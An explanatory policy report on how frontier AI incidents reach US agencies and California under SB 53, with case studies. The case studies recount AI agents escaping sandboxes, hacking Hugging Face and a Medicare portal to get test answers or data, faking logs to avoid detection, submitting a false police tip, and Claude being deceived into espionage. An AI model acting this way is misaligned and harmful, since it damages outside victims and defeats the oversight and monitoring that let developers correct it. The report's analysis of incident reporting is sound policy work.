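# Sharing frontier AI incident information with US national security and intelligence agencies

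## What is a frontier AI incident, and which federal agencies need to hear of it?

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models can find and exploit flaws in software, and can work for long stretches as agents, taking actions on computers with little human supervision. A crime or an accident involving such a model can become a matter of national security. The developer is often the first to know, and sometimes the only one. Federal agencies that could help the victim, warn others or trace a culprit depend on someone to tell them.

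The incidents that matter most here are theft of a model's weights, misuse of a model for a cyberattack, and loss of control of a model or agent.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If hackers working for a foreign intelligence service broke into a developer's network and copied the weights, they could run the model on their own machines, where the developer could not see what they did with it or switch it off.

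In a misuse incident, the model stays where it is and a customer uses it against someone else. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a state that opens several accounts with an AI provider and runs hacking operations through them.

Loss of control can occur without an attacker. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it.

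### Target and source

Federal agencies have had definitions for hacking for years, but they had none that covered the visa form case until October 2026. That month, NIST's AI testing centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents misbehave, mainly in training and testing. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence, and CISA is the civilian cyber defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is the administration's term for AI in general and does not imply superhuman ability.

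NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures define the agent's task or maintain human oversight of it. They can be implicit, so an action can count even if it breaks no written rule. An incident need not harm anyone outside the company; an agent that escapes its limits and affects nothing else still counts.

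An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an attacker plants text on a web page to hijack an agent that reads it (a prompt injection), or secretly builds a backdoor into the model, the agent's actions count as instructed, and the agencies would treat the attacker as the primary cause.

A footnote compares this with NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which is roughly an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a system or some information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But a control incident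 may involve no hacking. The agencies mention agents that operate machinery, contact outsiders or move money without authority.

Applied to some simple cases, the two definitions come out like this:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign hackers copy a developer's model weights | Yes, at the developer | No |
| A customer uses a model to break into a hospital's network | Yes, at the hospital | No, because the customer directed the model |
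| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak files | Yes | Not on that ground, because the hidden text counts as an instruction |
| An agent under test breaks into an outside server unprompted | Yes, at the server's owner | Yes |
| An agent under test contacts strangers without authority | Probably not | Yes, if the action is significant |

Misuse fits this scheme awkwardly. The incident happens at the hospital, but the developer, whose own systems may be intact, has the record of what the customer asked the model to do. One could argue that the customer has also broken the developer's acceptable use policy, which would give the event a second way to meet NIST's older definition. Five months earlier, Raunak and Cihon had proposed a division that accommodates misuse more clearly, with attacks on AI, including model theft, in one category and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI in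 another. Their examples of malfunction included hallucination and flattery that encourages a user's delusions. The October definitions cover only a small part of that second category, cases where an agent oversteps its operator's limits, and leave out misuse.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find an unguarded way out of its test environment, but an engineer happens to close it before the agent uses it. Hoefer argues for collecting such cases on grounds familiar from other safety fields, that repeated near-misses can reveal persistent weaknesses that a single accident may not.

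The agencies do not say how severe an action must be to count as "significant". They advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list a common scoring system among the work still to do. The NSA (2026) press release on the guidance describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance itself does not require real-world impacts. A company that took its threshold from the press release would report fewer incidents than one that used the definition in the guidance.

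### What each agency would do with a report

The federal government already divides responsibility for cyber incidents under the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016 and implements a presidential directive, PPD-41. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, keeps the directive's four "lines of effort". Federal agencies lead asset response, threat response and intelligence support. The fourth is the victim's own response, which private companies run and pay for themselves.

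CISA leads asset response, which means helping the victim protect its systems and working out who else is exposed. If a developer reported stolen weights, CISA could, on request, send a team to hunt for intruders still in the network. It would also look for other companies with the same weakness and warn them. CISA asks organisations to report at once with whatever they know and to send updates later. It takes reports through a web portal, by email and by telephone. It also passes what it learns to investigators, so the FBI may hear of an incident that a company reports to CISA.

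Threat response means pursuing whoever carried out the attack. The Justice Department, the FBI and a joint task force of investigators lead this work, which includes collecting evidence at the victim's premises, attributing the attack, linking it to other cases and finding ways to disrupt the attackers. The FBI is also the country's lead counterintelligence agency, so a report of a theft might also prompt it to search for an insider who helped the thieves. In a case of misuse, the FBI may well be the natural agency to contact first, since the developer's account details and logs are evidence of a crime against somebody else. The FBI can then notify victims who don't know about the break-in.

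Under the plan, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, is responsible for intelligence support and provides it through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. ODNI compiles what is known about the threat, identifies what the government does not know and coordinates any intelligence collection needed to find out. It also issues threat reports at a classification level that suits the incident, and seeks declassified or downgraded versions when the people who need them lack clearance. A developer whose model weights were stolen would want to know who took them and what else the same group was after, and much of the answer might be classified.

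The plan's coordination mechanisms start to apply at level 2 of a federal severity scale. From level 3 upwards, an event is a "significant cyber incident", one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy or public safety, among other things. CISA, the FBI and the ODNI's cyber centre may then work together in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The theft of a leading model by a foreign state would very probably qualify. Control incidents fit less easily, because the plan covers only the cyber component of any event. It covers an agent that breaks into a server, but may not cover one that contacts strangers or operates a machine without authority, even if the developer finds the behaviour alarming.

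The NSA leads none of these lines. It contributes foreign signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and a cybersecurity service that mainly protects national security systems and defence contractors. If its analysts had the technical traces of a theft, they could look for the same traces in what they already collect abroad. They could do less about an agent that had left its test environment on its own, although the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October guidance on such cases. The agency is also reorganising. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported in September that the NSA would replace its directorates with five centres, including one for AI and another for cybersecurity, and that a former official expected all five to be fully operational by January. The future of the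 Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, under which the NSA's website lists its AI security centre, was still undecided at that point.

NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has the most direct knowledge of the models themselves. NIST's page on the centre describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing and collaborative research. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as skill at hacking or at making biological or chemical weapons. It also works with the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. Its staff could help analyse incidents. After a control incident, they could try to reproduce the behaviour and check whether a fix had worked. After a theft, they could estimate what the thieves were now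 able to do. Although CAISSI is industry's contact for testing, NIST lists no investigative or emergency role for it, such as taking urgent calls about a break-in.

CAISSI's lines of command are also changing. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

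### Why the names changed

Both AI centres have other names in documents from before October 2026. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Carvao, 2025), and NIST's staff were still using that name in May 2026.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "era of super intelligence". Reuters was calling the centre CAISSI by 12 October. At the start of October, the menu on an NSA (2026) web page about quantum-resistant encryption still listed an Artificial Intelligence Security Center, but by the 20th the agency was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center. The order almost certainly explains both changes.

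The order changed little else. It uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for its new term and does not change documents already in circulation (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

The newest body with an interest in incidents, the Super Intelligence Force, also takes its name from the new vocabulary. Trump announced it in early October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. This White House task force coordinates federal work on AI, and within days it had told developers to disclose incidents immediately.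 It also covers more kinds of incident than the October guidance. Hoefer explains that it is concerned with breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) as well as with agents that overstep on their own. As head of the ODNI, Clayton leads intelligence support in a cyber incident, and as chair of the task force he coordinates policy on AI incidents of every kind, including those with no foreign adversary.

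### Three routes to Washington

News of an incident can reach these agencies in three ways:

- **Through a state.** California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category that their own laws define. In California the report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A state office may then pass it on to federal agencies.
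- **Directly from the company.** The developer contacts CISA, the FBI, the NSA, CAISSI or the White House itself.
- **Through an industry body.** The developer tells a group of companies that pool information about threats, such as an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, and the group or one of its members alerts the government. CISA also runs a joint forum with companies, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.

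## How did news of recent incidents reach the government?

In the best documented cases, a company told the government directly. This was usually the AI developer, and in one case it was the victim. None of these incidents is known to have been first reported through either of the other two routes, a state office or an industry body.

Four of the cases are control incidents from 2026, in which agents that OpenAI or Anthropic was training or testing acted on other people's systems. A fifth, from 2025, is a hacking campaign that outsiders carried out using Anthropic's model Claude. Much less is on record about theft.

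### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test questions.

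The technical report that OpenAI later published begins two months before the break-in. By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that supplied them with software packages. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. In late June, other agents took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use knocked Artifactory out of service. OpenAI took the service offline, and on 6 July it told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July.

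The takeover of Artifactory would very likely count as a control incident under the federal definitions, but those definitions did not exist until October. A report to CISA on 5 July would have arrived six days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The report might not have prevented anything, since an agency could easily have accepted OpenAI's judgement that it had dealt with the problem.

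Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected them and shut them out without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. The company said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. The first report to the authorities therefore came from the victim, which could not name the developer.

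OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

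Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had found the activity internally. Reuters' sources, as summarised in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (Paganini, 2026), said that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had heard of it. They also said that OpenAI recognised its own agent only after Hugging Face's post. OpenAI responded that the Reuters story had "several inaccuracies" but did not list them. California's Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in November, says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

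OpenAI's technical report reconciles much of this. The company's tools caught agents attacking its own network on 19 July, and Hugging Face's evidence then helped connect those agents to the earlier break-in. In all of these versions, law enforcement knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before announcing the incident publicly, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so the briefing must have come within about a day. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. It is unclear which officials heard first.

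OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep the White House informed. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) noted that the company was seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, spent part of the following week in Washington pressing for a quick release. A developer that wanted nothing from the administration might have been slower to inform it.

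More details came out over several weeks. On 28 July OpenAI said that, in the same incident, its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the owners of such services directly. That day an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had also hacked a Modal customer. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing and said they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time.

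A later letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, complained that the attack was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested. By then, investigators had found that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents had faked records of their actions or tried to alter logs to avoid detection. An official who relied on the July announcement would have had a poor idea of the attack's scale. OpenAI probably didn't know the scale then either, which is a good reason to treat a first report as provisional.

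Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The White House's voluntary framework for advanced models also lacked a process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### The Medicare portal

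After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found an earlier case in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

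Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events after the breach using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after that internal record.

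OpenAI sent its report by email to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. It described what its model had done on the server, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day. Staff found it during a daily inbox check on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, and after the weekend they began to test whether the flaw was real. OpenAI had called the matter a "security vulnerability", which may partly explain why staff at first handled the email like any other tip.

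They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That day Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, according to a Guardian timeline relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach.

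On 24 September, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and that the breach might have affected three other government systems. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it first. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

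It is unclear whether Australian law obliged OpenAI to tell anyone. The Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. It is also unclear whether or when OpenAI told US agencies that its agent had broken into an ally's systems.

The case is a useful warning for the US government because the delay continued after the company decided to report. The company sent its message to a real government security address, but it still took days to reach anyone who could judge its importance.

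### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on several unintended actions by its models, including the visa form case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them. Hoefer recounts that the department said its systems were never compromised. The government learned of the episode from Anthropic.

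The other case that drew attention was a false tip to the police. On 18 July Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

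According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed the incident in late September. It told the police on Wednesday 7 October, two days before publication. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the department had not known until then that anything had happened. Officers then searched the site's records and found the tip, which the system had marked as spam and never forwarded. The police publicly objected to the delay. Anthropic said that it had notified every agency involved in the incidents and had briefed the White House on those that affected federal, state or local bodies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders responded within days by warning AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

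The tip caught by a spam filter and the unfinished forms probably don't fit any of the four categories in the state reporting laws. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the categories require actual harm, and that the fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Even under the broader federal definition, whether the tip qualifies is debatable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. It seems fair to infer that the model was also not supposed to lie to the police, but it is harder to say whether one unread tip is a "significant" action.

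### Misuse of Claude for espionage

When a customer misuses a model, the developer may see the attack before its victims do. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking operation that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They persuaded the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and it did most of the work with only occasional human direction.

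Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, closed the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities, which it did not name. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic first detected it. None of the three state reporting laws was in force at the time.

The government was notified much faster than in the Medicare or Philadelphia cases, partly because Anthropic was reporting someone else's crime. Anthropic could also identify a foreign adversary and offer evidence that investigators could use, and the victims might still have had intruders in their networks. A company has less to gain from reporting a control incident quickly, because the report is mainly about its own failure.

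### Theft and the cases nearest to it

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have confirmed a theft of its model weights. The closest well-documented activity is often called distillation, in which a company sends a leading model huge numbers of ordinary queries and trains its own model on the answers. The company never obtains the weights, but it can reproduce some of the original model's abilities at far lower cost than developing them from scratch.

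In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". Here too the developer saw the activity first, in its own account records, and chose what to pass on. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also issued a joint advisory in 2026 on Chinese firms that extract capabilities by querying US models. Such an advisory sends information the other way, from the agencies to companies that may be targets.

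Extraction is a poor guide to how stolen weights would be reported. It happens through ordinary access to the model over weeks or months, and the developer can follow it in its logs. Thieves who copied the weights would try to leave no trace, so the developer might never find out.

On 9 October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, raising the possibility of an insider breach. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights. The case shows that law enforcement can become involved in a suspected security breach at a frontier developer, but it is not a confirmed model theft.

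An older intrusion better illustrates what companies may leave unreported. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and its board but not the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and so did not see a threat to national security. They may have been right, but the FBI and the intelligence agencies are better placed to judge that, and they could not do so because nobody had reported the intrusion to them.

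### Where the time went

The table sets out the main dates for the five incidents that have a usable timeline.

| Incident | Event | Developer's detection | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Publication | Clear legal duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Warnings on 27 June and 5 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | Hugging Face noticed by itself; learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; administration 20–21 July, from OpenAI | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Arguably not |
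| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September; read 11 September | Australia: as for victim. US: unknown | 24 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic visa applications | One in May, 19 in August 2026 | Exact date unknown | By 10 October; exact date unknown | State Department: as for victim. White House: by 10 October | 9 October | Probably not |
| Anthropic police tip | 18 July 2026 | Late September | 7 October | Police: as for victim. White House: by 10 October | 9 October | Probably not |
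| Espionage campaign using Claude | Start unknown; under way in mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During the following ten days; exact dates unknown | During the same period; agencies unnamed | 13 November 2025 | State laws not yet in force |

Slow detection caused most of the delay in the cases where the dates allow a comparison. The Philadelphia police did not hear of the false tip for 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know about it until the last week or two. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. A law requiring a report within, for example, three days of discovery would have removed most of those 29 days but none of the 55. Better monitoring would have reduced the delay more, at least in these two cases.

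Detection may already be improving. The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to search old records, where it found the Medicare breach. A first search like this is bound to produce some very late reports. Both companies have since promised tighter controls. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

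The developers also decided whom to tell and how. OpenAI told the administration within about a day of realising what had happened at Hugging Face, but it used a public tip address to inform Australia of a break-in at a government agency. Anthropic briefed the White House. Going to the White House is understandable for companies that depend on the administration's goodwill, but the White House does not lead any of the four lines of effort in the federal cyber response plan. Someone there would have to pass the details to CISA, the FBI or the intelligence agencies before they could act.

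Hugging Face was the only victim to discover an incident without being told. It is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, and it caught the agents within days. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police noticed nothing until a developer wrote to them. If OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed silent, those two incidents might still be unknown.

These cases are too few to show how often incidents occur or what share of them the government hears about. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count may include many trivial events, but it is far higher than the number of cases with a public timeline. Fortune counted only six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in the batch that OpenAI published in September. The California Attorney General also complains that OpenAI answered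 subpoenas with, among other things, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected security incidents. Some of these may be notices to victims or agencies that the public has never seen, so the government could know more than the published record suggests.

Every incident in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. That is weak evidence that their competitors have had fewer. A developer with no published incidents may have better controls, or it may not have searched its logs.

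## Can a state pass an incident report to federal agencies?

A state may forward an incident report to federal agencies, but it does not have to. A more basic problem is that developers have no clear duty to tell the state about most of the incidents described so far.

California's reporting law has applied since 1 January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a reportable incident the same way, so most of what follows about California's definitions will also apply in the other two states.

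### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training such as fine-tuning. Failing to report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million when affiliates are included. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

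Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies the law covers, because companies do not have to publish how much computing power they used. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, though the true number was probably higher.

Any of these events is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
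2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside any test designed to provoke it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price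 does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt, even though theft by a foreign intelligence service is probably the incident that the FBI and the NSA would most want to hear about. If the thieves used the model a year later in an attack that injured people, the theft would become reportable. But the developer would first have to connect the injuries to a copy of the model that it cannot observe, and by then the theft would be hard to trace in its own network.

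The loss-of-control category has the same gap. An agent could break into a dozen companies without creating a duty to report if nobody was physically injured, the damage stayed below the catastrophic threshold, and the agent did not deceive its developer in the way the law describes.

The law covers misuse even less well. LawAI points out that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, whatever their scale. The espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 would therefore almost certainly not have been reportable, even if the law had been in force. One could argue that the hackers' occasional directions to Claude were too slight to be "meaningful" oversight, but the campaign would still have had to cause harm on a catastrophic scale to be reportable.

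The Legislature chose this narrow scope. A September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to events that result in harm. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines theft of model weights more broadly, to include cases that cause property damage but no injury. However, that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not require companies to report anything.

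### How soon, and in how much detail

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

The 24-hour rule is the one part of SB 53 that might get incident information to a federal agency quickly, because in many cases the appropriate authority would be the FBI. But the developer chooses which authority to notify, and notifying a local police department might well satisfy the law. The rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, which, as LawAI notes, usually means that someone has already been harmed and more harm is imminent. Deception of the developer is the exception, since it can qualify before anyone is hurt.

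Cal OES's reporting form must cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could comply in one paragraph, without naming the victims, providing the addresses of an attacker's servers or saying whether the attack was still going on. If the developer learns more, it can amend the report but doesn't have to.

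Arnold and Llerena list the questions that a brief summary of the Hugging Face breach left open: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. A federal analyst would need much the same information. CISA or the FBI could learn from the state's report that something had happened and whom to call. That is useful, but they could not do much with the report alone.

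### Testing the Hugging Face breach

Nobody was physically injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the known losses were far below $1 billion, so the breach could only have been reportable as deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three elements and conclude that the breach may meet some of them but does not clearly meet all three.

Arnold and Llerena first consider whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding that some of them faked records or tried to alter logs makes deception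 much easier to establish.

The evaluation's purpose also matters. OpenAI designed it to bring out hacking skills in a controlled setting, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that it was meant to produce an attack on a real company, so they think this element is arguably met. The later findings also support that view, because the evaluation tested whether a model could exploit software flaws, not whether it would falsify its logs.

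The last element is whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury or billion-dollar damage. They accept that an agent's actions could have greater consequences if it is better at hacking, but say this is true of most improvements in AI.

There is also a reasonable argument that the incident did show a material increase in catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out together without anyone telling them to. An event can show that a disaster has become more likely without coming close to being one. But SB 53 does not say how large an increase is "material" or what to compare it with, so a company's lawyers could easily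 defend a decision not to report.

State officials took the narrow view. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and neither company's triggered the law.

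Arnold and Llerena point out that the wording also creates a circular problem. Reports are meant to let the state ask whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident shows greater risk, but the duty to report depends on the answers, which a developer may need a full investigation to find.

California has instead had to get information through an investigation, which led OpenAI to admit more than 80 losses of control. The lawsuit the California Attorney General filed in November relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

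OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight. However, an order from the governor cannot change the four statutory categories. The law provides for the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, but not the definition of an incident.

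### Permission to share

Once Cal OES has a report, SB 53 allows the office or the Attorney General to send it to the Legislature, the Governor, "the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". The same clause covers reports from whistleblowers. Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

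The law allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to federal agencies but does not require it to. Cal OES must review each report from a developer, but it can then lawfully take no further action, and it faces no deadline. If a developer took the full 15 days to report an intrusion and Cal OES spent another month deciding whether to share the report, CISA might first hear of the intrusion about six weeks after its discovery.

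The clause also leaves officials to work out which federal agency should receive a report. CISA would be the natural choice for stolen weights, perhaps with the FBI. For an agent that had deceived its developer but attacked nobody, CAISI's technical staff might be more useful, although CAISI has no emergency role. California officials would need to know which agency suits each kind of incident and have a responsive contact there.

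SB 53 sets no conditions on what happens after a report leaves the state. A federal agency could pass it to other agencies or use it to investigate the developer. The law does not prevent California from negotiating conditions before sending a report, but a developer filing one cannot count on the state to do so.

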